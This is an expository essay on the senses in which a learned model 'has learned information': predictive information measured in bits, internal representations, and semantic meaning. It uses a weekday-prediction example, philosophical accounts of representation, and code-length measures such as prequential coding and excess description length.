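# Predictive information, meaning and representation in learned models

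## Three things "the model has learned information" can mean

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Language models, which predict how a text continues, are the best-known kind, and others label images, forecast the weather and play board games. People say that a trained model has learned something, such as French grammar, the rules of chess or the days of the week.

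"The model has learned information" can mean at least three things. The first, from information theory, is that training has made the model better at predicting new data, so sending those data to someone who has the model takes fewer bits than before. The second is that something inside the model carries information about a subject, such as chess, and the model's calculations use it. The third is that the model contains something that is about chess and can be true or false of it, as a sentence in a rulebook can. Anyone with the model and some new data can check the first claim by counting bits, but the count doesn't establish whether the other two are true.

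### Models that output probabilities

For each input, the models discussed here give a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities add up to 1. A weather model might give rain 0.7 and a dry day 0.3. A language model predicts a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

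A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and internal states. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Internal states are the intermediate results the network computes between a particular input and its output, so they change with the input. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment that edited only the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and left every parameter unchanged. For example, while the model processed "two months after April", the researchers could replace the part of the state that carried the month with the matching part from "six months after October". If the swap works, the model answers December, which is two months after October, instead of June. At the right point in the network, more than 95% of such swaps worked.

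Training data are the examples that the procedure uses to set the parameters, each paired with a label, which is the right answer. Held-out data come from the same source, but the procedure never uses them. A model with enough parameters can store its training examples and their labels, so it can score perfectly on them without being able to label new ones. Researchers therefore measure learning on held-out data.

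### Surprise, measured in bits

Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of inputs, and one wants to send the other the labels. They can agree on a code that uses short codewords for labels the model gives high probability and longer codewords for the rest. The best such code uses −log₂ *p* bits, called the code length, for a label with probability *p*. The code length is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, about 0.15 bits for 0.9 and about 6.6 bits for 0.01.

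Nobody can transmit 0.15 bits for a single label, but arithmetic coding gets around this by coding the whole sequence at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces as wide as the probabilities of the possible first labels. It keeps the piece for the label that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the second label, and continues to the end of the sequence. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the labels that occurred, and a binary number that identifies the interval needs about −log₂ of that width in bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) note in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the overhead is at most 2 bits for the entire message. A thousand labels with probability 0.9 each therefore take about 152 bits, plus at most 2.

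Ordinary training also reduces the total. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that the standard training objective for language models is a compression objective. Further training on suitable text improves compression further. For text written by language models, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, doubled the compression by adding a small set of parameters adapted to the subject area.

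Two averages complete the toolkit. Take a place where rain falls on 90% of days, at random. A forecaster who gives rain 0.9 every day pays 0.15 bits on each wet day and 3.32 on each dry one, or 0.47 bits on average. That average is the entropy of the source, and no code does better in the long run. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 pays 1 bit a day. One who always gives 0.99 pays almost nothing on wet days but 6.64 bits on dry ones, and averages 0.68. The average cost of a source's outcomes under some model's probabilities is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

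cross-entropy = entropy of the source + the model's excess

The excess, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.53 bits a day for the forecaster at 0.5 and 0.21 for the overconfident one. Training can reduce the excess but not the entropy, which is a property of the weather.

### A table and a remainder

Suppose a year of 365 days begins on a Monday. The input is a day number from 1 to 365, and the label is the weekday. We draw the day numbers for both training and held-out examples at random, with repeats allowed. An untrained model gives each weekday a probability of 1/7, so its loss is log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits per label.

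Two models master the task. One stores a table with 365 rows, a weekday against each number, and looks up the row. The other divides the day number by 7 and turns the remainder into a weekday: 1 is Monday, 2 is Tuesday, and so on round to 0 for Sunday. Suppose that both always give the right day a probability of 0.9 and split the other 0.1 evenly among the six wrong days. Each label then costs about 0.15 bits under either model, and either model saves about 2.66 bits per label. (The day number settles the weekday, so the entropy is zero here and the 0.15 bits are all excess.)

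The two models save the same number of bits, but their mechanisms are very different, as their predictions for day 400 show. Since 400 is 57 × 7 + 1, day 400 is a Monday, and the remainder model still gives Monday a probability of 0.9. The table has no row 400. If the table model falls back on 1/7 for each day, it saves nothing. If it starts again from the top and uses row 35, it gives 0.9 to Sunday, and its log loss on the true label is about 5.9 bits, much worse than with no training.

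The table generalises to held-out days in this set-up because any day drawn from the year has a number that already has a row. Held-out data are new draws from the same source, but they can repeat inputs the table has stored.

If both models are trained on only the first seven days, they differ within the year as well. The table saves 2.66 bits on each of those 7 days and nothing on the other 358, an average of about 0.05 bits per label. A learner, meaning the starting parameters together with the training algorithm and its settings, can still save the full 2.66 bits every day if it is designed to fit remainders. The same seven labels can therefore save one learner about fifty times as many bits as the other, so it makes little sense to ask how much information a dataset provides without specifying the learner.

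Real language models are hard to classify as either looking up weekdays in a table or calculating them from remainders. Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, asked a range of openly available models for the weekdays of 100 dates. When they answered immediately, the models with 4 billion parameters or more got between 34% and 84% right, and their errors were mostly one day off. Han and Liu suggest that the models recall dates and weekdays that occur together in text. The near misses are weak evidence for this, since miscounting by one would produce the same errors. Stronger evidence comes from asking for each date's place in the traditional Chinese cycle of sixty days. This takes the same kind of arithmetic, with 60 in place of 7, but no model got more than 4% right on the same dates. Putting a reference date and the counting rule in the prompt did not help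 the models when they answered immediately.

When they could write out their reasoning first, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters named a weekday formula in 93–99% of cases. Han and Liu warn that written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Still, it seems that a model with the same parameters can behave somewhat like a lookup table when it must answer immediately and somewhat like a rule when it can work through the problem first.

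### Where the senses come apart

In the first sense, what a model has learned is its predictive information, the number of bits it saves on new data from the same source because of its training. The table and the remainder model have learned the same amount about weekdays in this sense. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) build a measure of learning from such savings in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A footnote describes the information in question as "operational, algorithm-dependent predictive compression, not semantic or representation-level information". "Algorithm-dependent" refers to the point about the seven labels. "Operational" means that the number comes from a procedure anyone can carry out, without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions. Donoway and colleagues add that two models with similar scores may differ greatly inside.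 *Predictability, complexity and learning*, an earlier paper on prediction in data streams, also notes that predictive information measures the amount of structure without showing what that structure is.

Testing for the second sense requires looking inside the model. The remainder model computes an intermediate number that determines its answer. Changing that number from 1 to 2 while the model processes day 400 changes the answer from Monday to Tuesday. The table has no equivalent number, and changing row 12 changes the answer for day 12 but not for the other 364 days. Both models carry information about weekdays, but only the remainder model carries and uses information about the seven-day cycle. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point about tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. A program could predict every next board perfectly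 from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Whether a model uses information matters as much as whether it carries it. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose internal state has two halves. The first half holds a good model of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the second. Weekdays are a real case that comes close, because the model has information about the day but doesn't use it in the way one would naturally guess. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the seven days lie in a circle in the internal states of two language models, which would suit counting in sevens. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what day is three days after Friday?" by adding in ordinary base 10 and then converting the sum to a weekday. It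 gets 92% of these questions right for steps of up to a week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous dial, with no sign that the gaps between them stand for times of day.

The third sense is semantic information, which is about something and can be true or false of it. This sense is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such information. Suppose a factory numbers its pegs and paints them in a rotation of seven colours, and the same learner is trained on the peg numbers and colours, with the colours coded 0 to 6 as the weekdays were. The parameters, internal states and code lengths can all be identical to those of the remainder model trained on the calendar. Yet if the two models hold information *about* anything, one holds information about days and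 the other about pegs. That difference can't come from the bits or the mechanism, so it must come from something else, perhaps the model's history or how people use it.

A model can also save many bits where few people would speak of meaning. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs, fed in as strings of grey levels. It compressed them to 43.4% of their raw size (not counting the size of the model itself), compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. The model had predictive information about photographs, but it would be a stretch to conclude that it had learned what was in them. Conversely, Donoway and colleagues observe that a model might understand a domain deeply and still score low on their measure, because it already showed that ability before the training in question began.

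### Heard in another sense

This ambiguity matters mainly because people don't say which sense they mean. Someone with evidence for one sense usually just says "it learned X", and the listener takes it in another sense. Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

*Bits That Count*, a paper on how training brings out the abilities of language models, measures the information that models "learn" in bits saved. It reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance, and explains that so few are enough because the model already had the ability. A reader who takes "learn" to mean that the model acquired the skill during training could easily conclude instead that one example taught it.

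The most common mistake is probably to infer a model's inner mechanism from its good predictions. When a network predicts the paths of planets accurately, for example, people may say it has learned the physics of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested such a network and found that it predicted trajectories very well, but that its force law made no physical sense. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) later trained networks whose internal states did track the forces, by letting them see only the planet's last two positions. These networks predicted less accurately than networks that saw a long stretch of the orbit and fitted an ellipse to it. Anyone who assumed that the network with the lower prediction error had learned better physics would have chosen the ones that fitted ellipses.

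## What meaning and representation require beyond correlation

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, deliberately left meaning out of it. An engineer designing a telegraph line needs to know how likely each message is, but not what it means. Shannon wrote that the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), his co-author Warren Weaver divided the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how well that meaning produces the conduct the sender wants. Shannon's theory deals directly with only the first level, and so does code length. Other writers have since tried to say what the second level requires.

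### Possibilities ruled out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, identify the content of a sentence with the possibilities it rules out. In their example, a census records only whether each of a community's three inhabitants (A, B and C) is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four types, so the community can be in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. The sentence "A is male and young, and B is female and young" leaves only C's type open, so it is true in 4 states and rules out the other 60.

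To measure this content, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each state a probability on logical grounds, before anyone has any evidence. If *p* is the total probability of the states in which a sentence is true, they have two measures of its information:

cont = 1 − *p*

inf = −log₂ *p*

If all 64 states are equally likely, the sentence about A and B has a *p* of 1/16, so its cont is 15/16 and its inf is 4 bits. The formula for inf is the same as the one for code length, but code length uses the probabilities a model gives to data, while this *p* depends only on the language and a rule for dividing probability among the states.

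A contradiction is false in all 64 states, so it rules them all out and has the most information a sentence can have, with a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result. They don't require information to be true, and they call a contradiction "too informative to be true". The sentence "17 × 19 = 323" rules out nothing, so it has no information, although it may be news to someone who hasn't done the multiplication. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assume an ideal receiver who already knows all of mathematics.

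That idealisation causes trouble for the weekday models. There are 7³⁶⁵ ways to assign weekdays to the days of a year. A full list of the right weekdays rules out all but one of them, so it carries about 1,025 bits if all the assignments are equally likely. "Day 1 is a Monday and the weekdays repeat in order" rules out the same assignments, so the list adds nothing for a receiver who already has that sentence. Within the year, then, the table and the rule have the same content, and working out an answer from the rule adds none. A wrong list also scores as high as the right one, because "day 12 is a Sunday" rules out as much as the true sentence, "day 12 is a Friday". And the measure applies only to sentences. Before using it on a network, someone has to decide which sentences the network amounts to, and most of the disagreement is about that decision.

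The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to avoid the result that contradictions carry the most information by requiring information to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes his theory, in which semantic information consists of well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. A statement's informativeness is 1 − Θ², where Θ is its distance from the situation it describes. An exact description has a Θ of 0, so its informativeness is 1. A tautology has a Θ of 1 and a contradiction has a Θ of −1, so the informativeness of both is 0.

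False statements can be useful, though. Suppose exactly 200 people will come to a party. The caterer learns more from "201 people will come", which is false, than from "between 100 and 200 people will come", which is true. Floridi allows for this by separating how informative a statement is from whether it counts as information. But Fresco and Michael argue in *Information and veridicality* that the truth requirement fails if information is meant to help explain human cognition, and their point seems to apply to models too. If a lookup table wrongly stores Sunday in row 12, then on Floridi's account the other 364 rows hold information and row 12 doesn't. But the table handles every row in the same way, and anyone explaining its answer for day 12 has to mention the wrong entry.

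### Signals and errors

Fred Dretske started from signals such as smoke, which can carry the information that there is a fire without anyone saying so. In his 1981 account, a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal, and would be less than 1 without it.

Dretske's definition suits internal states well. If the remainder model never makes an error, the number 1 inside it guarantees that the day is a Monday, so it carries that information. But suppose a fault sometimes produces a 1 on a Tuesday. We would naturally say that the model sometimes mistakes a Tuesday for a Monday. On Dretske's definition there is no mistake, because a 1 now carries only the information that the day is a Monday or a Tuesday, which is true every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the usual example, a small dog sometimes triggers someone's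 concept of a cat, and the problem is to explain why the concept means "cat" and not "cat or small dog".

Jerry Fodor answered that dogs trigger the concept only because cats do, and not the other way round. This doesn't obviously help with the faulty model, since a circuit that sticks at 1 on some Tuesdays would do so whatever happened on Mondays.

Another answer, teleosemantics, appeals to function. Frogs snap at small black spots because in their evolutionary past such spots tended to be flies, and catching flies helped frogs survive. The spot therefore means a fly, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that the account works only for things that undergo natural selection, and that it makes meaning depend on the past.

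Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a test that uses only a system and its present surroundings. They scramble the correlations between the two and check whether the system becomes less able to keep itself in existence, which they measure by how low its entropy stays. If someone moves birds that have hidden food in a forest to random places, the birds can't find their stores and are more likely to die within the year. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean carries on for the next hour much as it would have done. The amount of semantic information is the least correlation that must remain for the system to persist as well as it did. They call the rest "meaningless bits". Information can also do harm, such as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it, and would be better off without the correlation.

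Both weekday models fail this test, as a rock does. Scrambling the link between day numbers and weekdays would make their answers worthless, but their files would stay on the disk. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider theories that count information as meaningful when it helps a system achieve a goal, such as reducing prediction error. They conclude that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. A model could therefore have a great deal of predictive information and no semantic information in their sense. The researcher has to choose where the system ends and over what period to test it, and the result might change if the system included the people who delete useless models.

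### Correlation is too cheap

These accounts don't explain how a model works out its answers. To explain that, philosophers of cognitive science appeal to representations, internal stand-ins that a system uses to deal with something else. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, often for any intermediate activation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that treating every causal intermediary as a representation leads to "an utterly vacuous outlook".

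Carrying information can't be enough by itself. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(state; weekday) = H(weekday) − H(weekday given the state)

Suppose the first internal state in either weekday model is a copy of the day number. The day number determines the weekday, so the last term is zero and the copy carries all 2.81 bits about the weekday before the model computes anything. It would carry the same 2.81 bits even if the model's later computation ignored weekdays. Mutual information is also symmetric, so weekdays carry just as much information about the state, but nobody thinks weekdays represent the state. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it as well as about the streets. It represents the streets because drivers use it to navigate them.

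### Used, and possibly wrong

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three conditions that many accounts of representation share. A pattern of internal states represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. To test for use, a researcher would remove the information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

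To show what misrepresentation involves, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, BERT has a state that normally tracks parts of speech but is wrong for this word, and correcting that state to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If BERT had no information about parts of speech, it could not misrepresent the word's part of speech, because it would not be representing it.

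Harding explains what makes "verb" the wrong setting by drawing on Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, which ties correctness to a task that the system performs robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property that the input lacks. This solves the problem of the faulty weekday model. The model learned to name weekdays, and a 1 leads it to answer "Monday", so a 1 on a Tuesday is an error however often it happens.

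Shea's approach may also explain why a model trained on the calendar is about days while an identical model trained on painted pegs is about pegs. Their training tasks differ if a task's description includes where the labels came from. Accounts based only on the roles of states inside the network can't distinguish the models, because those roles are the same in both. Harding notes that some philosophers who favour such accounts for language models add something outside the network, such as a causal link to the things words refer to.

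The cost is that meaning depends on history again. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", a being that forms by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. On the classical evolutionary view his thoughts would have no content, because they have no past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for language models because it doesn't make function depend on biological evolution alone. But chance copies remain a puzzle. If a network's random starting parameters happened to match those of the trained remainder model, it would name every weekday correctly without ever having learned a task. (It would also have no predictive information, since training would have saved it no bits.)

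It is often unclear which task matters for a language model, because developers train it in several stages with different objectives and users then set it new tasks in prompts. Harding leaves it open whether learning from a prompt can stabilise a task. She avoids the problem by letting the researcher choose the task, so a state represents a property only relative to that choice.

Yetman drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. On Yetman's account, a state is a representation if a system can exploit the information in it, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain whether behaviour succeeds or fails. A driver who sticks to the highways will do fine with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right, while someone who misreads a perfect map will get lost. This is true, but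 the first map is still wrong about the side streets, so the example seems to show that errors can be harmless, not that something incapable of error could be a representation.

Others may find three conditions too demanding. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses a similar set and responds to the objection that it inflates the idea of representation by arguing that existing theories already assume such conditions. Teleosemantics, for instance, explains why a state has one content rather than another, but presupposes that it has some content.

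Both weekday models can meet all three conditions. The lookup table never computes a remainder, but the entry it retrieves is an internal state until it outputs the answer.

| Condition | Lookup table: the entry it retrieves | Remainder model: the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information about the weekday | Yes, for days 1 to 365 | Yes, for any day |
| The model uses that information | Yes: changing the retrieved Friday to Saturday changes the answer | Yes: changing 1 to 2 changes Monday to Tuesday |
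| Can be wrong | Yes, if training stored the wrong day | Yes, if the division goes wrong |
| Supports robust behaviour (Yetman's condition) | Only within the year | Beyond the year too |

So the lookup table can represent the weekday of day 12. But it doesn't use the fact that days 12 and 19 are a week apart, so it can't give the weekday of day 400. A claim that a model represents something therefore has to specify what the model represents and for which inputs. Yetman treats lookup tables as the main alternative to representations, but accepts that there is no universal threshold for robustness. Whether a state counts as a representation depends partly on which behaviour one wants to explain, and in which environment.

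### What belief would add

A model could represent many things without believing any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They give four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
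- **Coherence:** the marks fit together logically, including across negations, combinations and rephrasings.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks in deciding what to output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a method has found a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined other researchers' method for reading truth and falsehood from a model's internal states. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can be nearly as consistent as truth.

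A model that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly, so the possibility of error needs no separate standard here. Both weekday models can answer that day 8 is a Monday, but neither can process "day 8 is not a Monday", so neither has a set of marked sentences that could be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets their standards. They think that if none does, it would not be very useful to describe language models as having beliefs.

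### Is prediction all there is to explain?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model trained to predict text could track the truth as a means of predicting it. They are replying to Murray Shanahan's 2022 argument that a bare language model has no real knowledge because all it ultimately does is predict sequences. In their view, this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people track the truth about some things, partly because it helps. A sceptic therefore cannot conclude that talk of representation or belief adds nothing just because a model's goal is prediction, though the reply does not show that any model does track the truth.

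Some sceptics compare language models to compressed files. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Yetman answers that compression may be how representations form. The remainder rule, for example, compresses a table of 365 rows into one short calculation. But a model can also compress without finding a rule, so good compression doesn't show whether the model has formed representations.

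Harding considers a more radical possibility, that all talk of representation in these models is misleading. People could still describe which outputs a network gives for which inputs, and how it manipulates its activations, but between these two descriptions there would be no true account of which properties it keeps track of. A sceptic of this kind would miss that the remainder model divides by 7. Someone who knows this can predict the model's answer for day 400 and the effect of changing a 1 to a 2, neither of which can be learned from its score on held-out days. Experiments are needed to find out whether a similar account is true of a language model.

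*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues in the opposite direction, from predictive success to representation. It adapts the "no miracles" argument for scientific theories, claiming that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal states didn't at least roughly correspond to things in the world. But the lookup table's success in predicting every held-out day of the year is no miracle, because it has stored them all. The network that predicted the paths of planets using a nonsensical force law is another counterexample.

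The argument is more convincing when a model succeeds on inputs it can't have stored, but there are other explanations even then. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect the children from school, starting somewhere she has never made the trip from. She may use a map in her head, but she could also try every road until she finds the school, or turn right whenever she can and happen to get there. If we know only that she collected the children, we can't tell which method she used.

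A sceptic can accept that the remainder model has a mechanism and still deny that its numbers are *about* days. This position is harder to refute. If the calendar and peg networks differ in meaning only because of their histories or uses, the sceptic can ask what the word "meaning" adds to a description of those histories or uses. Harding thinks researchers don't have to answer this first. Even if language models have no meaning of their own, explaining them in terms of representations can be useful, and researchers still need a principled way to find and change those representations.

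## Counting what was learned by code length

A count of bits can measure what a model gained from a particular set of training data, but it can't settle whether the model has a mechanism or a meaning. The finished model's loss isn't enough to measure that gain, because it doesn't show the loss before training or how many labels training took. Donoway and colleagues start from the number of bits needed to send the training labels to someone who learns from each one as it arrives.

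### Sending labels to a receiver who trains along

Suppose a sender has a list of inputs with their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. Both have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training algorithm, including its settings and the seed for any random choices. They work through the list, repeating three steps:

1. The sender codes the next label with the current model's probabilities, which takes −log₂ *p* bits.
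2. The receiver's copy gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the label.
3. Both train their copies on that label in the same way, so the copies stay identical.

This is prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), and the total number of bits is the prequential code length. The number of bits for each label equals the model's loss on that label before training on it. By the end, the receiver has the labels and the trained model, although the sender never sent any parameters. Further passes over the same labels add no bits, since the receiver already has them. Networks usually train on batches of examples, in which case the sender codes a whole batch before each update.

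The obvious alternative is to send the parameters, but this takes far too many bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the options on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Without a model, the labels take 166,000 bits. The parameters alone of a million-parameter network, at 32 bits each, take about 200 times as many. Prequential coding took 45,300 bits, using a network that reached 93% accuracy on new photographs. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it reduced the code length from 199,000 bits to 4,100. An older method, which codes each parameter only as precisely as needed, took 89,000 bits on CIFAR-10 and 22,200 on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier concluded that a network can have many parameters and still compress its data.

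A large network can overfit the first few labels and then predict the next ones worse than chance. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network beat chance on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its running total of code length took 5,000 examples to recover from the bad start. Switching between models along the way reduces the effect of this bad start.

Blier and Ollivier suggested separating the model from the data by taking the prequential code length of the labels and subtracting the code length of the same labels under the final model. They interpreted the difference as the information that the trained parameters contain about the labels.

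### Excess description length

A model that has memorised its training labels pays almost nothing for them, even if it has learned nothing that helps with other data. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of *new* labels. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ are the losses on the first pass through *n* labels, and *L* is the final model's average loss on held-out data, the excess description length (EDL) is

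EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Suppose a learner's losses on four labels are 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and its final held-out loss is 0.5 bits per label. Sending the four labels takes 8 bits and sending four new ones would take 2, so the EDL is 6 bits. The table compares this learner with three others that finish with the same held-out loss.

| Learner | First-pass losses | Total | Four new labels | EDL |
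|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Better prepared | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unprepared but quick | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Unprepared and slow | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 2 | 14 |

(The slow learner improves only on later passes over the same labels, which add nothing to the total.)

All four finished models could have the same parameters, so EDL describes the training run, not the contents of the resulting model. A high EDL also does not mean that the learner did well. The slow learner has the highest EDL because it kept needing longer codes for labels that the quick learner could already predict.

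Donoway and colleagues prove this dependence on the algorithm with two learners whose learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, differ by a factor of ten. Both can reach the same final loss, but the slower one accumulates more loss during training. They consider this dependence a feature, since training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. But comparing the EDL of two models or tasks makes sense only if the algorithm stays the same.

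EDL also differs from the total improvement. If the losses in the table are averages over many datasets, the unprepared learner's loss falls from 4 bits to 0.5, an improvement of 3.5 bits per label. Its average loss on the first pass is 2 bits, so the improvement splits into 4 − 2 = 2 bits and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, and only the second part is EDL per label. Under the assumptions of Donoway and colleagues, the first part is never negative, so EDL per label is a lower bound on the improvement, although they describe EDL as an upper bound.

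The receiver needs all 8 bits to rebuild the model, and nobody has a way to do it with 6, so we can't assume that the 6 bits measure the size of what the model now holds. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call this kind of subtraction a non-rigorous heuristic for that reason. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a closely related quantity, the area between the loss curve and the level where it flattens out, to estimate the description length of a final model.

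Qiu and colleagues found a shorter code that does work. A "student" model generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a "teacher" trained on real data picks which ones the student trains on. The sender transmits only the choices, and the receiver regenerates the candidates from a shared random seed. A choice takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. In tests on text and images with 100-million-parameter models, this method used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and the whole code was shorter than even the heuristic's estimate. However, the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

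### What the theorems assume

A measure of information gained should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL isn't negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Each label is encoded before the model trains on it, so its expected code length is the expected loss on new data at that point in training. Expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all *n* labels, of the expected loss when each label is encoded minus the expected final loss. If the expected loss never rises during training, no term in the sum is negative.

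Nearly everything here depends on the assumption, which must also hold on later passes, when the model is training on labels it has already seen and memorisation is most likely. Donoway and colleagues say that it can fail with high learning rates, overly long training, or an algorithm that memorises at the expense of generalising. A single run can also give a slightly negative value by chance.

EDL comes from an earlier measure, surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, designed for comparing ways of presenting data to a small predictor. They choose a target loss ε, add up the amounts by which the loss exceeds it, and continue along an endless stream of data:

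SDL = Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε), for *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

Here *L*(*i*) is the expected loss on new data after training on *i* labels. Rankings by prequential code length can change with the size of the dataset, a problem Whitney and colleagues wanted to fix. They tried several sets of features for recognising MNIST digits. With 60 labels, features from a network that had learned to compress and reconstruct digits gave the shortest code, 94 nats against 123 for features from a network trained on photographs. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) With 31,936 labels, the photograph features gave a much shorter code than the digit features, 2,165 nats against 4,898. SDL avoids ranking the features prematurely, because with only 60 labels no predictor has reached the target and the method can report only lower bounds.

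Donoway and colleagues define SDL differently, over *n* labels and relative to the lowest loss that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. Since that loss is usually unknown, EDL replaces it with the loss the model did achieve, which is measurable. EDL is never larger than this SDL, apart from error in estimating the held-out loss. The paper's theorem shows that the gap *per label* shrinks to zero with unlimited data, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that EDL converges to SDL. Suppose the expected loss on label *i* is 1/√*i* bits above the best possible. After 10,000 labels, SDL is about 200 bits and EDL about 100. After a million, they are about 2,000 and 1,000. The gap per label has fallen from 0.01 bits to 0.001, but EDL is still half of SDL. In this example, the original SDL of Whitney and colleagues would be infinite if its target were the best possible loss.

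Regret is a third such quantity. It is the difference between the prequential code length and the code length of the same labels under one fixed model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which proposes a measure of learnable structure for observers with limited computing power, gives the textbook definition, in which the fixed model is the best one in hindsight. If the fixed model is instead the one that training produced, regret is the difference that Blier and Ollivier proposed.

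### Random labels

Donoway and colleagues test their measure on several toy problems. They state that the expected EDL is zero in one where the labels are random and so can't be predicted from the inputs. Take 1,000 labels, each drawn uniformly at random from ten classes. A model that gives every class a probability of 1/10 needs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to encode each label and 3,322 bits in total. If it still gives those probabilities after training, encoding 1,000 new labels also takes 3,322 bits, so the EDL is zero.

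A model that memorises may do worse than chance on new labels, however. Suppose that it trains on the same labels until it has memorised them all, and becomes overconfident. On a new input, it gives one class a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest among the other nine. It then needs about 5 bits per new label on average, so its EDL is 3,322 − 5,000, or about −1,678 bits. As Donoway and colleagues say, memorising doesn't help with new labels, but it can make the model's predictions of them worse. Their proof gets its lower limit of zero from the non-negativity theorem, whose assumption this model violates.

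EDL can also be positive when the labels are random. If a model starts out overconfident, uses 5 bits to encode each of the first 100 labels and then settles at chance, its EDL is about 168 bits. It has learned that the classes are equally common, which saves bits, but nothing about how inputs relate to labels. Donoway and colleagues mention that the starting model should be well calibrated, but they also say that a substantially positive EDL shows learnable structure in the data, which in this example is only the classes' equal frequency.

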